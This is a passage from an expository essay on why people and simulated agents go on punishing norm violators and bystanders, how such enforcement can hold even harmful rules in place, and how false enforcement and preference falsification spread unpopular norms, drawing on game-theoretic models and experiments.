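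Giving agents a separate trait for each kind of punishment changed this result. The weak group's boldness dropped to 1.61, while the strong group's did not change. Strong agents now punished the weak group's violations more readily and seldom punished lenient members of their own group. With a single trait, they could not have punished the weak group readily without punishing one another just as readily, and each punishment within the group costs the punisher 2 points and the punished member 9.

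More efficient enforcement benefited only the strong agents. It made the weak group obedient, but strong agents went on committing violations as often as before. Each time a strong agent commits a violation, it gains 3 points and the weak group loses 10. Prietula and Conway describe the outcome as a "norm against others defecting".

### Punishing gets cheaper as violations get rarer

A second way to stop the regress relies on punishment being rarely needed once most people comply. In the public goods game described earlier, contributing all 20 tokens costs a player 12, whatever the others do. Punishing costs 5 tokens per free rider, so a punisher spends nothing when everyone contributes. If each of the three other players mistakenly fails to contribute once in 50 rounds, a player who always punishes spends an average of 0.3 tokens a round, a fortieth of the cost of contributing.

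Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson built an evolutionary argument on this difference in 2003. Leaving punishment aside, a cooperator earns *c* less than a defector, however many defectors there are. A punisher earns less than a cooperator who never punishes by roughly

*k* × (share of defectors),

where *k* is what a punisher would spend if everyone else defected. As defectors disappear, this gap shrinks almost to nothing, and only mistakes keep it open. Within a group even a tiny gap gradually wears punishment away. But if groups also compete, and more cooperative groups displace less cooperative ones, a modest advantage for groups with many punishers can make up for it. Competition could not so easily rescue cooperation without punishment, because the cost *c* never shrinks.

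If human punishment evolved through competition between groups, people might punish free riders more when their group faces a rival. Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found this effect in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, and found that competition did not increase the punishment of cooperators. This fits the theory, though people could also have learned to unite against rivals in other ways.

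### Copying the majority

In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) argue that people gain less by refusing to punish at each higher order of punishment, because they have fewer occasions to act. A bystander needs punishing only if someone has broken the norm and the bystander has failed to punish them. Punishing someone who spares that bystander requires yet another failure. Henrich and Boyd add a weak tendency to copy whatever most people do, and at some order this tendency outweighs the gain from refusing.

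In their model, groups of *N* people go through a cooperation stage and then a series of punishment stages, with a separate trait for each. People who intend to cooperate or punish fail to do so with a small probability *e*. Punishing costs *φ* and takes *ρ* from the target. Between rounds, people copy both the successful and the majority, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on copying the majority. If a share *p* of the population has the cooperative or punishing version of a trait, that share changes by

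Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *α*)*D* + *α*(2*p* − 1)],

where *D* is the payoff advantage of that version, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The last term is positive whenever more than half the population has it.

Without punishment, *D* is −1 for cooperation, so conformity can protect cooperation only if *α* exceeds ½. Henrich and Boyd reject this as unrealistic, because no new practice could then spread, however useful. For punishment at the last stage, stage *i*, the requirement is far weaker:

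*α* > (*eφ*/*ρ*) × (*Ne*)ⁱ⁻¹, approximately.

With groups of 20, an error rate of 1% and three-for-one punishment, the strength of conformity, *α*, must exceed about 0.0033 with one punishment stage, 0.0007 with two and 0.0001 with three. Any tendency to conform, however slight, is therefore enough to sustain punishment at some finite stage. Punishers at that stage then make punishing advantageous at the stage below, and so on down to cooperation.

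The formula assumes that *Ne* is less than 1, so a group makes fewer than one mistake per stage on average. *Ne* approximates the chance that a group makes at least one mistake, which is 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ. In a group of 200 with the same error rate, that chance is 0.87, so each further stage lowers the requirement by only 13%. Large groups therefore gain little from higher orders of punishment, although the requirement at the first stage is already low.

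Even stable punishment may be too mild to deter. If cooperating costs *C*, punishment alone makes it worthwhile roughly when *Nρ*(1 − *e*) exceeds *C*. If punishment falls short, conformity has to cover the rest, which requires

*α* > (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*), with *x* = *Nρ*(1 − *e*)/*C*.

*α* must exceed 0.09 when expected penalties cover 90% of the cost, and one third when they cover half. Henrich and Boyd suggest this may be why Americans pay more tax than the risk of a penalty would justify.

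Conformity also counters the drift that reduced vengefulness in Axelrod's program. When nobody breaks the norm, *D* is zero but the conformity term *α*(2*p* − 1) is not, so a majority of punishers grows even with nothing to punish. A majority of non-punishers also grows, and a population in which nobody cooperates or punishes is just as stable. Henrich and Boyd therefore add another process, in which people imitate more prosperous neighbouring groups, to explain how cooperation spreads.

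### Waiting until enough others will join

The first few punishers face many violators and have no one to share the losses from punishing them. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who act only when enough others are willing to join them. At the start, each punisher gives up some payoff to signal that it is willing to punish. It then cooperates and punishes only if at least *τ* others have signalled too. Otherwise, it defects like everyone else and loses only what it gave up to signal.

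Punishers also lose less when they punish together. In Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's main example, each of *m* punishers loses *k*/*m*² when punishing one defector. Four punishers each lose a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, and a quarter in total. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles justify this by arguing that a target who faces several people is unlikely to hurt any of them. Without this reduction, punishers would have to be much more common before punishment could become stable.

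In groups of 18 with a threshold of three others, punishers have an advantage only when a group has exactly four of them. Each is then indispensable, because if one dropped out, the rest would not punish and cooperation would fail. With five or more, any one of them would do better to leave punishment to the others, and with three or fewer, their signals achieve nothing. Punishers therefore spread only if groups with exactly four are common enough. As punishers multiply, more groups have a surplus of them and the advantage disappears, so the population settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Four punishers in a group of 18 are enough to secure about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds could bring.

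Second-order free riders exist in this mixture but do not destroy it. Agents that cooperate when they see enough signals, but never punish, do better than agents that wait for a punishment before cooperating. They replace those agents, and the share of punishers stays about the same. Liars, which signal to trigger punishment but leave the punishing to others, are more dangerous. Signaling must reduce an agent's payoff enough to make lying unprofitable, and in the main example it reduces the payoff one and a half times as much as cooperating does.

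Holding back does not by itself allow punishment to take hold in a population without punishers, because a rare punisher in a randomly formed group still loses by sending a signal that nobody answers. Rare punishers could spread only when similar individuals were grouped together slightly more often than chance, at a level that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles took from estimates of relatedness in human foraging groups. Even then, the benefit of cooperating had to be large. In groups of 18, thresholds of one to three let punishers spread when each contribution brought the group four times what the contributor gave up, but no threshold did when it brought only twice what the contributor gave up.

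The model resembles the organised punishment of the Turkana and the Mbuti more closely than do most experiments, in which individuals punish alone. It also does not rely on the link between cooperation and punishment that Yamagishi and Takahashi proposed, because punishers and non-punishers cooperate under the same conditions after the first round.

### Whether people punish bystanders

Each of these models depends on people having some reason to keep punishing, and a metanorm in Axelrod's sense depends on people punishing bystanders who fail to punish. The experimental evidence that people do this is mixed. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, ran three experiments in which participants played a cooperative game and could then reward or punish one another. Participants supported those who had rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them or by punishing people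 who had not given rewards. But they neither rewarded those who punished free riders nor punished those who didn't, and they did not think better of the punishers.

In *When do we punish people who don't?*, Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019) asked participants to judge someone who had let a wrongdoer off, using both games with real money and descriptions of everyday situations. Participants consistently punished observers who had let the wrongdoer off, but they punished victims who did so less, and sometimes not at all.

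This may explain Kiyonari and Barclay's result, because a free rider in a cooperative game usually harms every other player, so anyone who doesn't punish is a victim letting the offence go. Witnesses in Axelrod's game are also victims, since each loses a point when someone violates the norm, so his metanorm penalises the kind of inaction that people seem most willing to forgive.

Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, studied whether observers would punish on behalf of others when they had lost nothing themselves. Two players each chose whether to send 16 points to the other, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. If both sent points, each ended with 72. If only one did, the sender ended with 24 and the other player with 88. Either one or three observers could then punish the players, spending one point to remove three. In one condition, the three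 observers could afterward punish each other. The participants, 254 at a British university and 262 at an Indian one, played once and anonymously.

In Britain, an observer punished a defector less when two other observers were present, as the second-order problem predicts. When observers could punish each other, they punished those who spared defectors and those who punished cooperators, which encouraged them to punish defectors. The three observers together had to spend at least 5.3 points more on punishing a defector than on punishing a cooperator to cancel the 16 points gained by defecting. They spent enough to make cooperating the better choice for a player who expected the other player to cooperate. In India, observers also punished those who spared defectors, but they punished less overall, and players still earned more by defecting.

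Actual cooperation in Britain did not rise accordingly. It was 67% with one observer, 81% with three, and 63% with three who could punish each other. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 20 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Kamei and colleagues explain the British results by people's wish to punish about as much as others do. In the simplest version of their model, a person with sensitivity *s* to deviating from the average spends the average minus 1/(2*s*) on punishment. If everyone spends slightly less than the average, the average falls, much as contributions do in games without punishment. Henrich and Boyd avoid this decline by giving people only two options, to punish or not. When people can choose how much to punish, conformity slows the decline but doesn't stop it unless those who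 underspend also face a penalty.

### What a designer can set

A developer who controls every agent can set many of these conditions directly. In a simulated agent, a single parameter can govern punishment of both violators and bystanders. The developer can also make every agent a punisher from the first day, which removes the problem of getting punishment started, and can make agents that copy strategies give extra weight to the most common one. For agents that learn, these settings are only a starting point. A developer can reward a neural network for punishing both violators and bystanders, but the network may learn the two habits separately, and training may then weaken the one that lowers its total reward.

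The operator of an environment can also shape incentives for agents with different owners. It can decide how much a sanction takes from the punisher and from the target, how large groups are, and who sees what. It can publish the number of agents willing to punish and tell them when they have reached the threshold. It could also improve on the costly signal in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model by taking a deposit from each volunteer and keeping it only if the agent fails to act. This would make lying expensive without charging honest punishers much.

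Lowering the error rate is less clearly beneficial. It reduces the burden of punishing, but in Axelrod's game lenient agents survived because few violations were visible. An operator might therefore stage an occasional violation to find out which agents still respond.

The operator cannot decide how much the agents gain by cooperating, which depends largely on the task, and Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's rare punishers needed that gain to be large. The operator also cannot count on a majority of punishers for others to copy. Such a majority has to arise from the choices of many owners, each of whom would do slightly better with an agent that keeps the norm and leaves punishment to other owners' agents.

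## Why the same enforcement can hold any rule in place

These accounts of why agents keep punishing apply whatever the rule is. If agents punish everyone who breaks a rule and everyone who fails to punish, they can keep the rule going whether it helps them, harms them or makes no difference. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

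### Moralistic strategies

Some punishers pay to punish because they gain from it. In the four-player game, A gained 3 tokens over two rounds by fining D, because D's later contribution enlarged the pool that A shared. According to Henrich and Boyd's account of the 1992 paper, punishers who profit this way can spread at first but never beyond a modest share of the population. But their punishment depends on the rule being useful, since A would have had no reason to fine D if contributions had been worthless.

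An agent with a moralistic strategy follows the rule, punishes anyone who breaks it, and punishes anyone who should have punished and didn't. Sparing someone who failed to punish is also a failure to punish, so the last instruction covers every further level of punishment. The threat works only if agents keep meeting and don't know which round will be the last.

The condition for stability is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose *N* agents all use this strategy. Following the rule takes *C* from each of them, and a punisher gives up *φ* to take *ρ* from its target. An agent that breaks the rule saves *C* and then loses *ρ* to each of the *N* − 1 others. An agent that refuses to punish a violator saves *φ* and loses *ρ* to each of the *N* − 2 agents that did punish. Neither gains if

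(*N* − 1)*ρ* > *C* and (*N* − 2)*ρ* > *φ*.

The benefit of the rule appears in neither condition, because a violator enjoys it along with everyone else, and it cancels out of Henrich and Boyd's equations for the same reason. The equations leave out the small part that an agent gets back from its own contribution. Including it would make a useful rule slightly easier to enforce and a harmful one harder, but the difference is tiny in a large group.

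An invented variant of the public goods game requires each player to burn 12 tokens every round. In both the original game and the variant, the three players who comply each spend 2 tokens to fine a violator 6.

| Tokens at the end of a round | Contribute 20 to the pool | Burn 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player, if nobody complies | 20 | 20 |
| Each player, if all comply | 32 | 8 |
| Lone violator, before fines | 44 | 20 |
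| Lone violator, after fines of 18 | 26 | 2 |

In either game, a player who breaks the rule gains 12 tokens but loses 18 in fines. A player who refuses to fine the violator saves 2 tokens but loses 12 in fines from the other two enforcers. Anyone who read only a log of violations and fines could not tell which group was getting richer.

Henrich and Boyd found the endless recursion logically sound but hard to believe of people, and wrote that it "seems like a mathematical trick". Their remedy, copying the majority, is more plausible, but it can just as easily sustain a norm of burning tokens. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) combined biological and cultural models of how norms spread and also found that norms can be stable even when they lower the payoffs of both individuals and the group.

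### A hundred dials

Game theorists have a more general result, the folk theorem, about players who repeat the same game with no known end. If the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium can sustain any outcome that they could jointly produce and that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on that player. They sustain it by making life worse for a while after anyone departs from it. Game Theory 101's *Repeated Games and the Prediction Problem* treats the abundance of possible equilibria as a serious problem for using game theory to predict behaviour.

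*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023) illustrates the theorem with an imaginary prison. Each of 100 prisoners sets a dial between 30 and 100, and the temperature in Celsius is the average of the settings. All of them want it as low as possible, yet everyone sets 99 every round. If anyone sets a lower number than the rule requires, everyone must set 100 in the next round, and then the required setting returns to 99.

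A prisoner who turns the dial from 99 to 30 lowers the average by 69/100, which cools the room by 0.69 degrees. The next round is then 1 degree hotter than it would have been, so the prisoner ends up 0.31 degrees worse off over the two rounds.

Now suppose another prisoner is grateful for the relief and refuses to join the punishment, setting 30 while the others set 100. This cools the room by 0.70 degrees. But it also breaks the rule, so the others set 100 for one more round, which again makes the room 1 degree hotter than it would otherwise be. The prisoners therefore need no separate metanorm, because under the same rule they punish both a low setting and a refusal to punish one. Both calculations hold as long as a prisoner weighs the next round at least 70% as much as the present one.

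The highest temperature the other 99 prisoners can impose on one who stays at 30 forever is 99.3 degrees. No group could therefore hold a prisoner to a steady 99.5, but any temperature from 30 up to 99.3 can be an equilibrium. The prisoners here punish an act that helps everybody, so following the rule does not mean giving up a private temptation for the common good.

The blogger Scott Alexander used a grimmer version in *Meditations on Moloch*. LessWrong, the forum where jessicata's dialogue appeared, traces this version to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A country has two rules. Citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing any person who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. All of them hate the system, but none can safely leave it. Unlike the prisoners, they punish only the offender. They also punish criticism of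 the rules, which makes it much harder for them to find out how many others want to stop.

### Joint revolt

This kind of equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by deviating alone. In the comments on *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, one reader pointed out that if Alice turned her dial down and Bob copied her in the next round, they could have 98.6 degrees from then on, even if the other 98 kept punishing them. Another reader mentioned a stricter test, the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can gain by changing strategy together. Every rule above 30 degrees fails this test, because all 100 prisoners would gain by turning their dials down together.

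The worse the rule is, the fewer prisoners need to rebel for the rebels to gain. If *k* prisoners stay at 30 and the rest punish them forever, the room settles at 100 − 0.7*k* degrees, and the rebels gain if this is below the temperature the rule demands.

| Temperature demanded | Relief from deviating alone for a round | Extra heat in the next round | Rebels needed to gain by holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
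| 99 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| 98 | 0.68 | 2 | 3 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 20 | 29 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 50 | 72 |

The famous 99-degree example is close to the weakest one available, because the punishers have almost nothing worse left to threaten and two friends could bring the system down. At 50 degrees, which is still miserable, nearly three quarters of the prisoners would have to revolt and keep revolting. A moderately bad rule may therefore be a more realistic worry than an absurd one, since it leaves punishers more room to make things worse for dissenters.

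### Mistakes and imperfect sight

Accidents have a similar effect. Suppose each prisoner sets 30 by accident in one round out of a hundred. Somebody will slip in about 63% of rounds, so most rounds lead to punishment whether or not anyone deviates deliberately. A deliberate deviation causes an extra punishment round only if none of the other 99 prisoners slips, which happens 37% of the time. At 99 degrees, deviating saves 0.69 degrees now and adds an average of 0.37 later, so the rule fails. At 80 degrees, deviating saves 0.50 and adds about 7.4, so the prisoners keep obeying, even though their accidents keep the temperature close to 100 degrees nearly two thirds of the time.

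Mistakes can also multiply under a moralistic strategy. In a group of *N*, each offence obliges everyone else to punish, and if each of them forgets with probability *e*, one offence creates about *Ne* new offenders. With an error rate of 1%, an offence in a group of 20 creates 0.2 new offenders on average, and the chain soon dies out. In a group of 200 it creates 2, and each of those creates two more. Unless its citizens almost never missed an execution, Bostrom's country would have to kill more and more of them. A designer could prevent the cascade by giving the duty to a few named enforcers, whether the rule was good or bad.

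Which rules enforcement can sustain also depends on what agents can observe. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) requires strategies to remain rational for all sufficiently patient players at once, so that an equilibrium can't rest on one exact degree of patience. A version of the folk theorem still holds if players see every action perfectly. If they see only an imperfect public signal and have no shared randomising device, far fewer equilibria remain. In general, these involve only actions chosen without randomising, or behaviour that would already be an equilibrium in a single round. This restriction gives no general protection against bad rules, because a rule such as setting a dial to 99 involves no randomising.

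The enforcement can also weaken while everyone obeys, because a prisoner who would never join a punishment gets the same temperature as one who would. Nothing then keeps the willingness to punish from drifting away, as vengefulness did in Axelrod's program when nobody broke the norm. This drift erodes useful rules as readily as harmful ones.

### The objection that the starting point is contrived

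Many readers of jessicata's dialogue had the simpler complaint that prisoners who all want a cool room would never agree to a rule that punishes whoever cools it.

There is good reason not to treat the examples as forecasts. The folk theorem shows that an equilibrium exists but not how a population would reach it, and a lone moralist in a lawless population suffers the same ruinous losses as Axelrod's lone enforcer. But a bad rule may have begun as a good one. If the prison had once been freezing, the prisoners would have had good reason to punish low settings, and they could have kept doing so after it warmed up. The first prisoner to notice the change and choose a lower setting would look like an ordinary violator. In other cases, people enforce a rule that most of them privately dislike, because each believes that the others support it.

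Honour killings suggest that the problem also occurs outside thought experiments. One commenter on the dialogue cited parents who kill their own children partly because they expect to be punished if they don't.

Competition between groups could eventually remove harmful rules. Henrich and Boyd point out that a group with a better rule may attract imitators from poorer neighbours, grow faster or raise larger armies. This requires that groups follow different rules, and that conformity and payoffs within each group are strong enough to preserve the difference when people move between groups.

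Punishment can destroy that variety inside a population. As *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* explains, people tend to behave differently from one another if they gain less from matching others than from doing what they prefer, but sanctions may end this coexistence. Artificial agents that all work on one platform under one set of rules may have no neighbouring group that could outcompete them.

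### Paying to enforce a losing investment

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) provides direct evidence from a public goods game changed so that contributing no longer helped the group. The experiment put 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne into 58 groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 30 units a round and could contribute up to 20. In one version, every unit contributed paid 0.25 to each of the four players, so the group broke even. In the other, it paid 0.20 to each, so the group lost a fifth of what it contributed. Half the groups in each version could also punish, at the usual rate of one unit to remove three from another player.

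| Group's return per unit contributed | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no gain or loss) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.80 (a loss) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Both increases were statistically significant. Contributions started fairly high in every version and then fell in groups that could not punish, while punishment kept them from falling so far. Of the players who could punish, 72% did so at least once. Most punishment came from players who contributed more than their partners and went to those who contributed less. Players saw reshuffled labels every round and never learned who had fined them, so revenge can't explain much of the punishment. When asked why they had punished, players mostly mentioned fairness or raising contributions.

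In the loss-making version, players with the option to punish earned 10.8 units less over the whole game than players without it. This difference exactly equals the loss from their extra contributions (2.7 units × 20 rounds × 0.2), so it excludes the losses from punishment. Groups assigned an average of 39 penalty points each over the first 19 rounds, though half of them used about 12 or fewer and one used 277. Each point reduced the combined earnings of the punisher and the target by four units, for an average loss of about 39 units per group member. On average, enforcement therefore destroyed more than three times as much as the bad norm did.

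A second experiment, with 115 people, tested whether players shared a norm. Participants read the instructions of the loss-making game and rated how appropriate each contribution was, with a bonus for giving the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the only choice that wasted no money. Some participants also saw the record of a real group that could punish, and the more that group had punished, the more strongly they condemned zero contributions (a rank correlation of 0.67 among 30 people). Perhaps people infer from heavy punishment that the offence must be serious.

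Still, 3.4 units out of a possible 20 is weak compliance, far below what Fehr and Gächter's subjects gave under punishment when contributing was useful. The rule also wasn't arbitrary, because contributing looked generous. A player who gave one unit in the loss-making game lost 0.8 and gave the other three players a total of 0.6, while a player who gave nothing looked like a free rider. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* argues that punishers target people who fail to cooperate, whether or not that is unusual in the group. On that view, the players in Abbink and colleagues' experiment were applying a familiar idea of fairness where it did harm, and they might not have enforced a rule about burning tokens.

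Their experiment also had no metanorm, since nobody could identify and punish a player who had failed to punish. Ordinary punishment was enough to sustain a mildly harmful norm for 20 rounds. The experiment could not test how much longer, or how much more fully, people would have followed the norm if they had also punished those who failed to punish.

### Tolerating tolerance

In *Tolerate Tolerance*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, accepts that cooperation needs some punishment of defectors, and he is willing to think less of people for their own mistakes. But he tries not to think less of them for declining to condemn someone else, because punishing non-punishers "can lock an equilibrium in place even if it's harmful to everyone involved".

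Yudkowsky's example is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who ran an annual conference and found something kind to say about nearly everyone, including a notorious crank. If Yudkowsky thought less of Goertzel for this, he would in effect be refusing to work with anyone who did not share all his dislikes. Since people differ in what annoys them, a group that demanded shared dislikes would soon have few members left who could work together.

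Readers raised fair objections. One wanted a companion piece about all the cases in which tolerating free riders does damage. Another valued Goertzel's tolerance in private life but not as conference chair, where it might let bad talks through, though this reader then decided that the reviewers were probably more to blame. The distinction seems right, because someone who has agreed to judge has a duty that a bystander lacks. Penalizing neglect of that duty doesn't require everyone else to join in every condemnation.

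A third reader gave what may be the best reason for Yudkowsky's advice. If a sensible friend tolerates someone more than you do, it's worth knowing why, because the friend may have noticed something you missed. Punishing the friend suppresses that information. In the prison, a few people refusing to set 100 would be the first sign that the rule had lost its support.

Abbink and colleagues' results show the limit of this advice, since a group that tolerated every bystander could still waste its money on a bad norm. But its members could stop enforcing the norm without being punished for it.

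### What separates a useful rule

A rule that makes everyone poorer can still have high compliance and prompt punishment. Judging the rule requires comparing the group's payoffs with what its members would get under another rule or none. The benefit of cooperation, which cancelled out of the stability condition, matters in this comparison. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a cooperative group does better than an uncooperative one only if the benefit exceeds what members give up by cooperating plus what they lose in punishing one another's mistakes. Contributing in the ordinary public goods game can pass that test, but burning tokens and investing at a 20% loss fail it even if nobody is fined.

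A rule can be useful even if its content is arbitrary. Drivers need to agree on which side of the road to use, but which side they choose matters little. Some researchers think that harmless, pointless rules help agents learn to enforce important ones.

A second useful test is whether the agents would drop the rule if they could all do so at once and nobody risked punishment for suggesting it. The prisoners would drop theirs at any temperature above 30. Four players who all contribute and each earn 32 tokens would not choose to go back to 20. This test is less reliable if interests conflict, because a strong group may veto the repeal of a rule that lets it exploit a weaker group. An operator of artificial agents can often run both tests directly by switching off the sanctions in a copy of the environment, or by letting the agents propose a change without penalty, and then measuring what each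 agent gains or loses.

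## Enforcing rules that most members dislike, and purity spirals

The folk theorem doesn't explain how a group like the 100 prisoners would come to enforce a rule that all of them dislike. One explanation is that people hide their dislike of the rule and enforce it to protect themselves, so nobody has to persuade the group that the rule is good.

### Pretending, copying and punishing

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* applied the idea to communist rule in the Soviet Union. According to the summary in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005), people feigned support partly for fear that their neighbours would denounce them, while the neighbours were feigning support for the same reason. The theory also explains how such a regime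 can fall quickly, because once a few people say what they think, others find it easier to do the same.

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) distinguishes three ways that public agreement can arise without matching private opinion.

| | Why members go along | What a lone dissenter can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Herd behaviour | They think the others know better | Little hostility, and better information can turn the herd |
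| Pluralistic ignorance | They wrongly think the others approve of the norm | Others may join in once they see that nothing bad happens |
| False enforcement | The others really do punish | Punishment, some of it from people who secretly agree |

In herd behaviour, people conform by copying others, as they copy the majority in Henrich and Boyd's model, whereas false enforcement makes people conform through punishment. Pluralistic ignorance is an intermediate case, because people may fear a punishment that would never come. In Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, one laughing child is enough to end the pretence, but the adults would have punished the child if they had been false enforcers.

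Centola and colleagues argue that people may punish violators of a rule they wish would disappear in order to pass for true believers. True believers want others to follow the rule for the right reasons and have a special contempt for opportunists, so people who merely comply worry about looking like impostors. They worry all the more because people tend to overestimate how easily others can see through them. Criticising a violator is an easy way to seem sincere, because it is what a believer would do. In a witch hunt, for example, the accused could prove that a confession was sincere by naming other witches.

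This motive can lead members to enforce a rule, as a metanorm would, even if no one punishes bystanders, since a bystander already looks suspect. An explicit duty to punish might even weaken the motive. Willer and colleagues point out that when an honour code obliges students to report cheating, a report is weaker evidence of conviction.

### The Emperor's Dilemma

Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents on a grid whose edges wrap around, so that each agent has eight neighbours. A few agents believe in a norm, and the rest are sceptics who privately oppose it. Each agent has a strength of conviction, *S*. Believers have an *S* of 1 and always comply, while sceptics' values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. At the start, everyone acts on their private belief and nobody enforces anything.

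The agents then take turns, in random order, to look at their neighbours and reconsider. The pressure on an agent, *P*, is the share of its neighbours enforcing the norm minus the share pressing others to break it. A sceptic complies if

*P* > *S*,

and also enforces the norm if

*P* > *S* + *K*,

where *K*, set at 0.125, is the extra burden of enforcing. Agents that act on their real beliefs follow a different rule. They press others to do the same if *S* × *W* > *K*, where *W* is the share of neighbours acting against that belief. A believer therefore enforces the norm as long as at least two of its eight neighbours are breaking it, and then stops. Believers enforce less as compliance grows, but sceptics enforce more as other enforcers multiply around them.

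A lone believer puts a pressure of 0.125 on each neighbour, which makes about a third of them comply but is too little to make any of them enforce. Three believers in a row can make enforcement spread. The sceptics directly above and below the middle believer each border all three, so they face a pressure of 0.375, enough to turn about two thirds of sceptics into enforcers. If both start enforcing, the four sceptics at the corners of this three-by-three block also have three enforcing neighbours each. The pressure then spreads outward, and nearly 99% of sceptics with four enforcers among their eight neighbours will start enforcing too. Soon everyone near the three believers complies, and the believers stop enforcing while the sceptics continue.

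In simulations by Centola and colleagues, five believers scattered at random among 995 sceptics did not set off a cascade, but a very small group clustered together almost always did. Adding an equal number of sceptics with unshakeable convictions did not prevent it. When the researchers made the agents' decisions partly random, a cascade could start without any believers.

Cascades also depended on who could see whom. When every agent could observe the whole population, a few believers exerted almost no pressure, and a cascade needed about a third of the agents to be believers. Universal enforcement would have been stable in this case too, but a population that started out tolerant could not reach it.

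Long-distance links also made it harder for a few zealots to impose an unwanted rule. On the grid, two agents two steps apart in a straight line have three neighbours in common, and three enforcers can be enough to recruit a sceptic. Replacing local links with random ones reduces this overlap. With only one enforcing neighbour, a sceptic may comply but will not enforce. Cascades weakened once the chance of replacing each link exceeded about 1%, and they disappeared above 10%. Tight clusters can also help a group defend a useful rule. In Galán and colleagues' simulations, Axelrod's metanorm did better on networks with many triangles.

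Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem, in which people who see only their neighbours misjudge how popular the norm is. This slightly overstates the role of information, because the sceptics in the model respond to pressure and never estimate anyone's opinion. Distant links help them by diluting that pressure, and telling them the true level of support would not change their behaviour.

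Adding believers can also reduce conformity, because believers who are scattered through a mostly compliant population see little need to enforce the norm, and pockets of dissent survive among them. Under some conditions, five believers could establish the norm but 500 could not. The norm also collapsed when false enforcers gradually came to believe in it. Converts no longer needed to enforce the norm to prove their sincerity, and their convictions were too weak to make them enforce it for its own sake. In one run, all the sceptics were enforcing the norm by step 80. By step 560, enough of them had converted for compliance to fall steeply, and by step 600 two thirds of the population refused to comply.

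### Wine, nonsense and sincerity

The model assumes that people under pressure will enforce a view they don't hold. Willer and colleagues tested this on 52 students, who tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Wines A and B were identical, and wine C was the same wine with vinegar added. Each student believed that five other students were also rating the wines, but a computer program supplied those ratings. Four simulated tasters went first and gave A high marks and B mostly D grades, lower than they gave C. The student rated the wines next, and then the fifth simulated taster disagreed with the first four and gave A and B the same high mark.

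Everyone then graded the others' skill at judging wine, which gave the student a chance to punish the dissenter. Half the students graded anonymously and half publicly.

Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 had rated B below A. These students graded the dissenter below the tasters who had followed the consensus when their grades were public, but above them when their grades were anonymous. Students who had not gone along with the consensus preferred the dissenter in both conditions. Some of the 27 may sincerely have thought the wines tasted different, since 11 students rated B above the identical A with nobody urging them to. But that doesn't explain why the 27 graded the dissenter lower than the other tasters only when their grades were public.

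In a second experiment, Willer and colleagues asked 76 students to grade a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as deliberate nonsense, which they attributed to a distinguished Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A counts as 4. Those who graded it publicly, after four simulated admirers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Students who had joined in the praise graded the lone critic below their fellow admirers in public, but about the same in private. Unlike the wine tasters, they didn't privately prefer the dissenter, but both groups judged the dissenter more harshly in public.

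False enforcement also seems to convince others that the enforcer is sincere. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the same passage in a group discussion. Half learned that this person had then scored a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. The other half learned that the person had given both a 5. The students then guessed what opinion of the passage the person had given earlier in a confidential questionnaire, putting the enforcer's at 7.73 out of 10 and the non-enforcer's at 6.31. They were also less suspicious that the enforcer was pretending. The argument implies, as Kim and Zuckerman Sivan explain in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, that a group will enforce its norms as long as it has insecure members who need to look sincere.

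In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine, and the students ignored them. Willer and colleagues conclude that people may need some doubt about the truth before they conform, unless the pressure is much stronger. Punishing also required no sacrifice from the punisher, and the punishment was only a bad grade. The researchers expect fewer people to enforce falsely if doing so requires a sacrifice, although the sacrifice would make the display more convincing.

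This reward changes the second-order free-rider problem, because someone who punishes to look sincere keeps the whole improvement in reputation. That gives people a private reason to enforce a rule, and the reason is equally strong when the rule is worthless.

### When the standard moves

The norm in the Emperor's Dilemma is fixed, and an agent either complies or doesn't. But once everyone enforces a rule, enforcing it no longer makes anyone look more sincere than their neighbours, so agents who want to stand out have to demand something stricter. If others do the same, the standard keeps rising, and the result is a purity spiral.

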